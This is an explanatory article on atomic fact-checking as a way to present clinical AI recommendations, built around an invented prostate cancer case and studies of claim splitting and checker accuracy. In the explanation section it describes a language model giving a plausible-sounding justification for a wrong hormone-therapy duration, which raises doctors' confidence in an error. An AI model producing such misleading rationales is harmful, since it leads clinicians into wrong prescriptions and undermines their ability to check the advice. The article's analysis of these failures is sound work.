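# Atomic fact-checking as a way to present clinical AI recommendations, compared with explanations and source citations

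## One recommendation shown in four ways

In medicine, atomic fact-checking is a way to present an artificial intelligence (AI) system's recommendation for a particular patient. Software splits the recommendation into short statements, compares each one with a trusted clinical guideline, and marks it TRUE or FALSE. The reader, usually a doctor, sees each statement with its mark and the guideline text used to check it. Other systems present the same kind of recommendation on its own, with an explanation, or with a citation.

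### How a language model comes to recommend a treatment

The advice comes from a large language model, a program like the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then train it further to answer questions. Given a description of a patient, it writes a treatment plan piece by piece. It doesn't look anything up unless someone has built in that step. Models contain broad medical knowledge, but they also produce hallucinations, statements that are made up or contradict established knowledge, such as a wrong drug dose that looks just like a correct one.

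The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers using passages fetched from a chosen set of documents. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) used a typical setup in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, the study that brought the format into medicine. They cut guidelines on prostate and breast cancer into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A separate model, trained on abstracts of medical papers, turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then computed a vector for each question, found the seven passages whose vectors pointed in the most similar direction, and gave them to the language model along with the question. With RAG, a hospital can update the guidelines without retraining the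 language model.

Even when RAG retrieves the right passage, the model may not follow it. According to Vladika and colleagues, the model can still add information from its training that no passage supports, or combine several passages incorrectly.

### The guideline and the doctor

In a guideline, a medical society sets out recommended care for a condition. The European Association of Urology (EAU) has published one on prostate cancer since 2001 and reviews the new literature every year. For the current edition, EAU (2026), the panel screened 3,060 records. Each recommendation is rated "strong" or "weak" according to the quality of the evidence, the balance of benefit and harm, and how much patients' preferences vary. The panel warns that following its recommendations will not always lead to the best outcome and that a guideline can never replace clinical expertise. It also does not present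 the guideline as a legal standard of care.

The doctor still makes the decision and answers for it, so they need some way to check the advice behind it. American law applies a version of this idea in a 2016 act that took certain decision support software out of the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the act's conditions. One condition, quoted in the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software should enable professionals to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

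Doctors do not reliably catch AI errors on their own, even after training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but for one group the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in its suggestions. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and the group with the planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

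### The same advice, four times

A 68-year-old man has prostate cancer. His biopsy shows a grade group 4 tumor, on a scale where 5 is the most aggressive. His doctor can feel it in both lobes of the prostate but not beyond (stage cT2c), and scans show no spread. His PSA, a blood protein that tends to rise with prostate cancer, is 12 nanograms per milliliter. He is otherwise healthy, can expect to live well over ten more years, and does not want surgery. The doctor enters these details into an AI system and asks for a treatment plan. The patient and the AI's answers are invented, but the guideline text is real.

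In the plain format, the doctor gets only this:

> This patient has a grade group 4 tumor, which makes his cancer high-risk localized disease. Offer external radiotherapy with six months of androgen deprivation therapy. He should come to each radiotherapy session with a full bladder.

Androgen deprivation therapy (ADT) is hormone treatment that cuts off the testosterone prostate cancer uses to grow. Most of the answer is right. *EAU-EANM-ESTRO-ESUR-ISUP-SIOG Guidelines on Prostate Cancer* (Cornford, Tilki and colleagues, 2026), the pocket edition of the urology guideline, classes such a tumor as high-risk localized disease and recommends radiotherapy with ADT. But the ADT should last "two to three years", and that recommendation has a strong rating.

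Six months is an easy mistake to make. Cornford and colleagues recommend ADT for "four to six months" in intermediate-risk disease, in a sentence that otherwise matches the high-risk one almost word for word, including the radiation doses. A RAG system could easily retrieve both passages, and the model could then apply the intermediate-risk duration to a high-risk patient.

The error could seriously harm the patient. EORTC 22961, one of the trials the EAU panel lists, compared six months of ADT with three years in 970 men who had radiotherapy. Some had tumors of this man's stage, and others had more advanced disease. Five-year survival was 3.8 percentage points higher with the longer course. Another listed trial, RTOG 92-02, with 1,554 men, found no significant difference in overall survival between four months of ADT and a course two years longer, except among men in grade groups 4 and 5,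 which include this patient.

In the second format, the system adds an explanation, text or graphics that give reasons for the output:

> Some cancer cells may survive radiation, especially in a high-grade tumor, and lowering testosterone weakens them. Six months is enough for this effect and avoids the bone loss and hot flushes of longer treatment.

Bone loss and hot flushes are real side effects of ADT, and the first sentence is sound. But the second gives a plausible reason for the wrong number. A doctor who did not know the rule might become more confident that six months is correct. Vladika and colleagues note more generally that language models readily produce justifications for their answers, and that these can mislead.

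In the third format, a source citation follows the advice:

> Offer external radiotherapy together with androgen deprivation therapy for six months (EAU Guidelines on Prostate Cancer 2026, management of high-risk localized disease).

The citation leads to the right page, where a doctor can quickly find the correct duration. But a doctor who doesn't open it will see a wrong number next to a respectable source. UroBot, a urology chatbot that its developers describe in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), makes checking easier. It uses RAG and gives references within the answer, with previews of the source text. The reader still has to compare the answer with the source.

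The fourth format does that comparison for the reader. An atomic fact is the smallest statement in a recommendation that can stand alone and that someone could check. The invented answer contains five:

| Atomic fact | Verdict | Evidence on display |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a grade group 4 tumor. | TRUE | The doctor's own case description |
| A grade group 4 tumor that has not grown beyond the prostate is high-risk localized disease. | TRUE | Guideline, risk groups: grade group 4 or 5, or PSA above 20 |
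| Patients with high-risk localized disease who have radiotherapy should also have ADT. | TRUE | Guideline, strong recommendation: radiotherapy "in combination with long-term androgen deprivation therapy" |
| In high-risk localized disease, ADT alongside radiotherapy should last six months. | FALSE | Same recommendation: "two to three years" |
| The patient should have a full bladder at each radiotherapy session. | Neither fits | No passage on the subject |

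The first row needs a source other than the guideline, which contains nothing about this man. Vladika and colleagues let their system check statements against the doctor's question as well, because it could otherwise mark correct facts about the patient FALSE when no guideline mentions them.

The statement in the last row is hard to classify. Radiotherapy departments commonly ask patients to have a full bladder, but the pocket guideline does not cover this, and the basic format has only two verdicts. A checker that requires support from the guideline would have to mark the statement FALSE, the same verdict it would give a treatment that is at least eighteen months too short.

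The example is also favorable to the checker, which catches the one serious error. In Vladika and colleagues' tests, the actual checker, a language model, missed about half of the wrong facts on three of the four question sets. Their full method goes further than the display above by rewriting the facts marked FALSE and then the whole answer.

| Format | What the reader gets | Unit | Who checks the advice against the guideline |
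|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The advice alone | The whole recommendation | The doctor, from memory or by searching |
| Explanation | The advice and reasons for it | The recommendation, or a step in the reasoning | The doctor, who must also judge the reasons |
| Source citation | The advice and a pointer to a document or passage | The sentence or paragraph with the pointer | The doctor, by reading the source |
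| Atomic fact-checking | Separate statements, each with a verdict and a passage | The atomic fact | The software first, then the doctor if they read the passage |

### Where the format came from

Fact-checking began in journalism, where people do it by hand. The idea of breaking text into small units came from research on automatic summaries, where by 2004 researchers were splitting texts into single pieces of content to compare them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, combined the two to measure how accurate language models are in long answers. Whole sentences were too coarse for this because a sentence from the ChatGPT of the time held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

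Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split the answers into atomic facts, starting from a draft list that a model had made, and others checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score of an answer $y$ is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in the answer, $C$ is the source, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if $C$ supports a fact and 0 if it doesn't. ChatGPT averaged 58%. The prostate cancer recommendation, with three supported facts out of five, would score 60%.

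Min and colleagues checked whether a given source supports each fact, not whether the fact is true in general, because sources can disagree and users have to decide which one they trust. The medical version inherited this choice. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates the three assumptions behind the score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the information in the source neither conflicts nor overlaps. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, which is partly why Min and colleagues chose them. Treatment advice meets them less well. For example, the 60% above counts the full bladder and the length of hormone therapy as equally important.

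Vladika and colleagues' preprint (2025) applied atomic fact-checking to medicine, to their knowledge for the first time. They checked statements against guidelines instead of Wikipedia, and tested the method on written exam-style questions and on 40 anonymized cases from a tumor board, a meeting of specialists who decide together on a cancer patient's treatment. The purpose also changed. Min and colleagues wanted to compare models by averaging over many answers, but a doctor needs to know which statement is wrong in one answer about one patient.

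### Trust and appropriate reliance

Whether the format helps that doctor depends on whether we measure trust or appropriate reliance. Trust is how far clinicians say they believe the AI's output or would rely on it. Appropriate reliance is actually following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who trusts the invented recommendation completely will stop the hormone therapy far too early, while one who distrusts AI on principle may reject even the correct advice to give radiotherapy and hormone therapy. Relying on the recommendation appropriately means keeping nearly all of it and changing one number. A single rating of trust in the whole recommendation cannot show whether a doctor would do that.

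Automation bias is the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians, contrasts it with the goal of trust calibration, in which doctors match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. This bias can occur even when decisions become more accurate overall. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both effects in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

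Information meant to help doctors judge an AI system can raise their confidence in it without helping them judge it. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain (2024) showed physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with a model's predictions and information about its quality. After reading this information, they rated the model as more reliable, yet most could not describe how it had been validated, which they had just read about. The same may be true of atomic fact-checking. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which clinicians trusted recommendations more in this format than with traditional explanations, but the man with prostate cancer benefits only if his doctor notices the fourth row and changes the prescription.

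## Splitting a recommendation into atomic facts

The doctor can spot the wrong duration because it has its own row. In the AI's answer, "six months" was a detail in a mostly correct sentence.

An atomic fact has to be as small as possible and still make sense on its own. Vladika and colleagues give the example "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer." (Trastuzumab is a drug that targets HER2, a protein that some breast tumors make in excess.) The two requirements conflict because shortening a statement can remove words a reader needs to understand it on its own.

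### From prose to statements

The Munich system splits an answer into atomic facts after the language model has written it and before any checking. The same model, GPT-4o, does the splitting without retraining, using instructions and four examples of good splits. A medical expert with nine years in radiation oncology wrote the prompts and the examples. The team began with no examples, tried one, and settled on four.

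Splitting the invented prostate cancer answer into atomic facts requires a lot of rewriting. "He should come to each radiotherapy session with a full bladder" needs a noun in place of "he". "Offer external radiotherapy" is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so the splitter has to turn it into a statement about what patients should receive. This problem is common in medical writing. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checked summaries of hospital stays against patients' health records. Splitting doctors' summaries into sentences produced pieces of which 19.8% were not statements that anyone could judge, because they were vague, incomplete, or phrased as orders or questions. When a language model rephrased the same text as short claims, the share fell to 0.4%.

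The hardest part is context from elsewhere in the answer. The sentence about hormone therapy doesn't mention high-risk disease, which appears one sentence earlier. The splitter has to carry it over, and the verdict can depend on whether it does:

| Size | Statement | What the checker may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | Patients with high-risk localized disease should have external radiotherapy with six months of ADT. | Partly right and partly wrong, with one verdict for everything |
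| Self-contained fact | In high-risk localized disease, ADT alongside radiotherapy should last six months. | FALSE, because the guideline gives two to three years |
| Too small | ADT alongside radiotherapy should last six months. | Possibly TRUE, because the guideline gives four to six months for intermediate-risk disease |

The statement in the last row is the AI's one serious error. A checker that retrieves the intermediate-risk passage could reasonably mark it TRUE, and the doctor would then see the error labeled as correct.

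### How much context to add

In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) call such statements "too atomic". One of their examples is Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer who shares her name with other people. A claim that she won an athletics medal can look true if the checker finds a page about another Ann Jansson.

They propose "molecular facts", which meet two criteria. A molecular fact must mean the same on its own as it did in the original answer, and it must add as little as possible to achieve that. To make the second criterion exact, they consider the set $\mathcal{M}$ of all rewordings that can stand alone, and choose the one that the most documents support:

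$$m^* = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M}}{\arg\max}\ |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support the rewording $m$. In the prostate cancer case, "in high-risk localized disease" is a good addition because guidelines use that category. Adding "in a 68-year-old man with a PSA of 12 who does not want surgery" would describe the patient more fully, but no guideline passage covers exactly that man, so none could support the statement.

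Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people with shared names. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. The checker was correct on 68.7% of bare atomic facts. Three methods of adding context raised this to between 73.4% and 76.2%, and lengthened the average claim from 7.6 words to between 9.9 and 15.6. Even with context, accuracy on claims that the evidence did not support was at most 38.8%, up from 22.4%.

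Adding context can also bring in a second fact. In another of their examples, "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim about a *compilation* album. If the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention a compilation, the claim fails the check even though the date is correct. The added context caused this kind of problem in 1.7% to 9.6% of claims, depending on the instructions to the model. For a doctor, too much context is probably better than too little, because it produces a false alarm that the doctor can settle by reading the passage, while too little can let a mistake be marked TRUE.

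### What gets lost in medical text

Splitting medical advice into atomic facts often removes a condition, whereas the context missing from a biography's facts is often just a name. Suppose an AI system advises a patient's doctor to consider a year of trastuzumab after chemotherapy if her heart function is normal. The condition matters because trastuzumab can weaken the heart. One atomic fact that could be extracted from this advice is that the drug is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer, which is the example Vladika and colleagues give. This statement is true, but it omits the heart-function condition, the duration and the order of treatments. If the splitter writes that the patient "should have" trastuzumab, it also turns a tentative suggestion into a firm one. Splitting can also put a dose in a different statement from its drug.

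Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, measured how often splitters make such errors. They took 300 answers by verified doctors on a Reddit forum, had a language model expand them with explanations and sympathetic remarks, and split the results in several ways. One method was the original FActScore prompt, whose examples come from biographies. Another was their own, with detailed instructions and eight medical examples. VeriScore, an earlier system, extracts only claims that it treats as verifiable. The researchers then judged every claim from three of the answers by hand:

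| Splitter | Average claims per answer | Valid claims in the three answers |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 (18.7%) |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 (71.8%) |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 (90%) |

VeriScore has the cleanest output but misses many claims, and it extracted none from 14.7% of the answers. FActScore's splits were often misleading. One answer said that if certain tests were rare, the doctors might refer the patient to a specialist. FActScore extracted "The tests are rare", which was only a condition in the answer, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which omits that condition and doesn't identify "they". Across three answers, 17 of FActScore's 75 claims had lost a condition or a qualifier, compared with 4 of MedScore's 39. The sample is very small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that medical instructions and examples in the prompt help preserve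 these details.

Even good splitters sometimes combine things that don't belong together. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The model paired tests with conditions and produced the claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out an infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot do.

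Splitters also leave things out. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes, and some produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. Medical experts reviewed the splits of 20 notes in detail. They judged all of GPT-4o's facts correct and 88% understandable on their own, but only one of the 20 splits complete. A statement that the splitter drops is never checked, and a doctor who reads only the list won't know it existed. Treatment recommendations are shorter than most of these notes, so their splits may be more complete.

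A simple safeguard is to compare each new fact with the sentence it came from and delete it if it doesn't follow. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), this removed an average of 1.2 out of 43.5 facts for one splitting method. The check can remove invented facts like "The tests are rare", but it can't restore missing ones. In their main results, Vladika and colleagues score the verdicts and the final answers but not the splits, so it remains unclear how often their system dropped a condition.

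### Whether splitting makes the check more accurate

The usual argument for splitting is that a checker can overlook the wrong part of a mostly correct statement. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a typical case where strong evidence for two parts of a claim obscures the evidence against the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this among its recurring errors. When a claim with several parts was not split, the system accepted it on partial evidence. Splitting also helped with checking numerical claims in *QuanTemp* (2024), especially where the evidence conflicted.

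Other experiments found no benefit. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into its two to four atomic facts hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by the same factor. In *DecMetrics* (2025), splitting slightly reduced accuracy. A claim passed only if every one of its atomic facts did, so a claim that was correct in substance could fail because of one minor detail that was hard to verify. How claims are split also matters. In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), forcing every claim into fixed slots (who, what, when and so on) reduced accuracy on short claims, while splitting them only as far as their content required came much closer to the results without splitting.

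In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They split 399 complicated rumors from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and human annotators marked the sentences in news articles relevant to each one. Splitting improved accuracy significantly when the model saw each smaller claim next to its own evidence. When the model instead saw the same block of evidence after every smaller claim, splitting did not improve accuracy and often reduced it.

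The Munich system partly meets this condition because it runs a new search for each atomic fact. Vladika and colleagues found that this worked better than reusing the passages retrieved for the original question. But their software picks seven long passages by similarity, which is much less precise than a person marking the relevant sentences.

In the closest medical comparison, Chung and colleagues' software agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims in AI-written summaries. The sentences had an advantage, because the software retrieved the same number of items from the record in both cases, and a sentence held about 2.2 times as much information. The clinicians, however, agreed with each other more often on atomic claims (88.5%) than on sentences (84.7%). When a sentence contains one supported claim and one unsupported claim, it can be unclear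 which single label is right.

Better accuracy is a weak reason to split a recommendation. A stronger reason is that the doctor can see which part has a problem. Most of the general experiments lose this information because they combine the verdicts on individual facts into one verdict for the whole claim.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a split will preserve the truth of the original. Even a split that preserves truth can lose what the original implied. For example, "Surgery can cause incontinence, and this patient is worried about incontinence" implies advice against surgery that neither half conveys on its own, even if both are true.

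### Four kinds of statement

Clinical advice mixes statements that need different sources:

| Kind of statement | Example | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the patient | The patient has a grade group 4 tumor. | The doctor's case description or the health record |
| General medical fact | ADT cuts off the testosterone that prostate cancer uses to grow. | Textbooks and research papers, sometimes the guideline |
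| Guideline rule | In high-risk localized disease, ADT alongside radiotherapy should last two to three years. | The guideline |
| Judgment that a rule fits this patient | This patient should have radiotherapy with two to three years of ADT. | No single document |

The Munich system checks facts about the patient against the question the doctor typed. It can detect that the AI has changed a detail, but if the doctor entered the wrong tumor grade, the system will confirm it. Checking against the health record, as Chung and colleagues do, could catch that mistake, but records also contain errors, including outdated text copied forward.

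Checking general medical facts requires a broader library than guidelines alone, which may have no passage on them. The advice about the full bladder has the same problem. Huang and colleagues searched research abstracts, textbooks and a clinical reference work. They removed Wikipedia from their sources because the search sometimes returned the plots of medical television shows and films.

Atomic fact-checking works best on guideline rules, because the statement and the source have the same form. A splitter can therefore make advice easier to check by turning it into a rule. The AI's "Offer external radiotherapy" was about one man, but the statement in the previous section's table is about "patients with high-risk localized disease". A checker can use the guideline to confirm that statement, but not to confirm that this man belongs in the category, is fit for the treatment, or has good reasons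 to refuse surgery. If the splitter keeps the statement about him, the checker has to combine the guideline with the case description, and perhaps with information that is in neither.

### How many facts there are to read

In Vladika and colleagues' study, the median answer split into seven atomic facts, and the middle half of answers had between five and about nine. The real tumor board cases averaged more, at about 13 facts each (519 across 40 cases). The test questions on prostate and breast cancer averaged just under seven.

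Thirteen facts of 10 to 16 words each, roughly the length of Gunjal and Durrett's claims with context, come to only 130 to 210 words. The evidence would take far longer to read, because a 512-token passage is roughly 380 words and one full passage per fact would total about 5,000 words for a typical tumor board case.

In Chung and colleagues' study, three clinicians judged each of 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. At that pace, one doctor would need about half an hour to check 13 facts. The clinicians had to work from patients' notes, so a doctor with the right guideline passage already on screen should be faster. Still, few doctors will read every passage for every patient, and most will have to choose which marks to accept without checking. A display can hide part of the list, but merging facts to shorten it would bring back statements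 that are only partly right.

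## Checking each fact against the guideline

Few doctors will read every passage, so it matters a lot how the software assigns its marks and how often they are wrong. Vladika and colleagues describe both in detail.

### The five steps

Their system works in five steps, each with its own written instructions to GPT-4o:

1. Answer the doctor's question using the seven guideline passages most similar to it.
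2. Split the answer into atomic facts.
3. Fetch seven passages for each fact and mark the fact TRUE or FALSE.
4. Rewrite the facts marked FALSE and check them again, for up to three rounds.
5. Rewrite the whole answer with the corrected facts.

In step 3, the software turns the fact into a vector $u$ and compares it with the stored vector $v$ of every passage:

$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

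Each passage's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the fact's vector, which equals 1 when the two point the same way. GPT-4o then reads the fact and the seven highest-scoring passages. The team tried three, five, seven and ten passages per search, and found that seven gave enough useful text without too much irrelevant material. Neighboring passages share 100 of their 512 tokens, so a sentence at the edge of one usually appears whole in the next.

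Searching again for each fact helps because the doctor's question is broad. In the invented prostate cancer case, a search on the whole question would probably return passages on the general options for high-risk disease. A search on "In high-risk localized disease, ADT alongside radiotherapy should last six months" is more likely to return the sentence about duration. It would probably also return the similar sentence about intermediate-risk disease, and GPT-4o would then have to determine which one applies.

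Other ways of searching may work better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built a question-answering system on four heart and diabetes guidelines and had a language model choose the relevant sections from short summaries. This method found the right section more often than vector or keyword search, and it returned fewer sections.

The doctor's question also counts as a source in step 3, because no guideline mentions this particular man. But a question can contain medical assumptions as well as facts about the patient. If the doctor had written "I plan six months of ADT, which is standard for him", the checker might take that as support for the AI's error. A safer design would accept the question as evidence only for facts about the patient.

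If the checker marks the six-month statement FALSE, GPT-4o rewrites it using the retrieved passages, and the checker tests the new version, "two to three years". This works well when the guideline contains the right answer. The full-bladder statement is harder to correct because GPT-4o has no passage to use, so it might drop sound advice or invent a replacement. Vladika and colleagues attribute the answers that got worse to less relevant passages and to hallucinations that the correction may have introduced. A system could also stop after step 3 and show the doctor the FALSE mark instead of correcting the statement.

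### Catching more errors or raising fewer false alarms

The team adjusted the instructions on their validation set, 50 questions about prostate cancer. As they added worked examples to the instructions, the checker's sensitivity, the share of wrong facts it caught, rose from 44% with no examples to 62% with one and 78% with four. Its precision, the share of FALSE marks that were justified, fell from 95% to 71% to 61%.

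Vladika and colleagues chose four examples because a missed error is worse than a false alarm, which the system can dismiss during rewriting. That makes sense for a system that repairs its own answers. But a doctor who reads the marks directly has to deal with the false alarms, and may start to ignore FALSE marks if a third of them are mistaken.

*Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a study in which adding examples made GPT-4o and other models worse at judging summaries of patients' records.

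Repeating the correction loop reduced the average false alarm rate from 2% to 1% and then 0% over three rounds. The team also tried combining several GPT-4o verdicts on the same fact. This slightly improved the overall balance between sensitivity and precision but lowered sensitivity, so they left it out.

### Results on 215 questions

Medical experts checked the final system's verdicts on four sets of questions. Specificity in this table is the share of right facts that the checker marked TRUE:

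| Question set | Questions | Atomic facts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (prostate cancer) | 50 | 428 | 78% | 96% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Test (prostate and breast cancer) | 60 | 404 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Tumor board (real cases) | 40 | 519 | 46% | 99% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (an existing set) | 65 | 474 | 52% | 100% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

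The checker rarely objected to a correct fact, but it caught only about half of the wrong ones outside the validation set used for tuning, compared with 78% within it. Such a drop would be expected if the instructions had come to fit the validation questions particularly well. Vladika and colleagues argue that the system did not overfit, because the neurology results resemble those on their own test set. That resemblance suggests that a sensitivity of around 50% carries over to another specialty, but it doesn't explain the drop from 78%.

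Half of the tumor board answers improved, by far the best result. Vladika and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of real cases, which the guideline does not answer directly, leaving more to correct. Only 20% of these answers had no FALSE marks, compared with 88% on the test set, where most questions could be answered directly from a guideline passage.

The 50% figure is also less reliable than the test result because one medically trained scientist, under supervision, judged the tumor board answers, while four blinded physicians independently judged the test set and a fifth settled ties. Assessments of whole answers also changed between versions of the work. In Vladika and colleagues' preprint, 40% of the tumor board answers improved. *Development and Validation of a Fact-Checking Algorithm*, an early conference abstract by Domres, Vladika and colleagues, reported that 42% of answers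 to 40 prostate cancer questions improved and 2% got worse. The article's figures for 50 such questions are 20% and 8%, although the abstract and the article report the same sensitivity and specificity.

Even the physicians' judgments are less reliable than they appear. All four agreed in 85% of cases, but Fleiss' kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues explain that nearly all the facts were correct, so raters would agree most of the time by chance, which is known to lower kappa even when raters often agree. For the same reason, the 85% is a poor measure of how well the physicians agreed on which facts were wrong.

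### Where the 80% comes from

The article's abstract reports that 50% of answers improved and gives "an 80% hallucination detection rate", but no single system achieved both. GPT-4o achieved the 50% on the tumor board cases, and MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, achieved the 80% on the validation set.

With GPT-4o, the checker found 50% of hallucinations on the validation set, 38% on the test set and 25% on the tumor board cases. For inaccuracies, which the study counted separately, it found 58%, 50% and 27% on the same sets. These percentages are based on very few errors. Hallucinations made up 2% of the 404 facts in the test set, or about eight, so 38% is three. The tumor board figure fits one hallucination caught out of four. The neurology set had almost no hallucinations.

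On the validation and tumor board sets, overall sensitivity was higher than the detection rate for either kind of error. The experts also counted facts as wrong if they lacked information or context, so the checker must have caught those more often. A plainly false statement, like six months of ADT for this patient, therefore seems to have been harder for it to catch than an incomplete one, although Vladika and colleagues report that it frequently found and corrected wrong numbers, such as drug doses.

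### How often a TRUE mark is wrong

A doctor looking at a list of facts marked TRUE needs to know what share of those marks are wrong. Sensitivity doesn't measure this, because it is the share of wrong facts that the checker found.

On the validation set, 89% of all facts were right and marked TRUE, and 2% were wrong but marked TRUE. The share of TRUE marks that were wrong is therefore

$$\frac{2}{2 + 89} \approx 0.022$$

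or about 1 in 45. Because the published 2% is rounded, the true figure could lie anywhere between about 1 in 36 and 1 in 60.

A typical answer has seven facts. If all seven carry a TRUE mark and errors are independent, the chance that at least one mark is wrong is

$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^7 \approx 0.14$$

So about one in seven such lists would contain an error labeled as correct. But errors in a real answer are probably not independent. An AI system that puts a patient in the wrong risk group may get the treatment, dose and duration all wrong, which would concentrate the errors in fewer answers.

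The team also used the validation set for tuning, and sensitivity was much lower on the other sets. For those, the article gives percentages instead of counts, but the counts can be worked out with little doubt from the percentages and the number of facts. The tumor board results are consistent with about 34 wrong facts caught, 40 missed and six correct facts marked FALSE. About 40 of the 479 facts marked TRUE were therefore wrong, which is 1 in 12, or an average of one per patient. The same calculation gives roughly 1 in 40 for the test and neurology sets.

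Sensitivity was almost identical on the test and tumor board sets, but a TRUE mark was less reliable on the tumor board set because about 14% of the facts in those answers were wrong, compared with 5% in the test answers. A TRUE mark is therefore least reliable on hard cases, where the AI makes the most mistakes and the doctor most needs help.

Going by the rates for each category, about 22 of the 40 missed errors were hallucinations or inaccuracies, and the rest lacked information or context. Those 22 amount to about one false statement marked TRUE for every two patients. A newer model might catch more, but the article has no expert check of verdicts from a newer OpenAI or Google Gemini model.

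Checking each claim against outside evidence can catch errors that ordinary grading misses. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in AI answers to health questions and tested a checker that searched for evidence on each claim. They used 380 pairs of original and altered answers in which ordinary grading had missed the planted error. The checker extracted the error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of cases and marked 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall.

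But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Farrow and colleagues had not verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been justified. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than errors a model makes by itself. The Munich system also gives many warnings on hard cases, with at least one FALSE mark in 80% of the tumor board answers. But 85% of the FALSE marks on that set were justified, so its main weakness is the errors it misses.

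### Whether the answers get better

Vladika and colleagues also tested whether fact-checking improves answers on AMEGA, an automated benchmark with 20 patient cases and 1,337 predefined grading criteria. GPT-4o graded the answers. Scores rose significantly for all 16 models, and smaller models tended to gain more.

They compared the method with self-refine, in which a model writes an answer, criticizes it and then revises it. Self-refine has no separate verdict for each fact. The gains in AMEGA points were:

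| Model | Score before | Gain with fact-checking | Gain with self-refine | Significantly better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 1.1 | 2.9 | Self-refine |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | Neither |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | Neither |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | Fact-checking |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | Fact-checking |

Two other Gemini models and Gemma 3 27B showed no significant difference either. For GPT-4o, the model behind the main results, simply asking for a revision worked better than checking every fact. One likely reason is that a revision can add missing advice, whereas a fact-checker works only on what the answer already contains. The preprint suggests that small models handle many short tasks better than one large request for feedback. That fits the results for Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own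 computers.

In another automated test, GPT-4.1 scored GPT-4o's 50 validation answers for correctness, and the average was 66 out of 100 both before and after fact-checking. The experts judged that 20% of the same answers had improved and 8% had become worse. Small repairs to a few answers may not show up in an average.

These comparisons concern the final text. Self-refine gives the doctor a better answer but doesn't mark individual facts or show the guideline passages, so it can't replace atomic fact-checking as a way to present advice. A system could use self-refine to improve the answer and then check the facts in the improved version.

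### Finding the right passage, and the cost

The doctor needs a verdict on each fact and the passage that supports or contradicts that fact. Seven long passages per fact are too many to show, so the system has to pick the best one. On the test set, Vladika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and choose. Its first choice was correct in 75% of cases, and the correct passage was among its top three in 91.9%. This method did better than a more elaborate prompt, in which the model scored and then ranked the passages, and better than a plain comparison of vectors.

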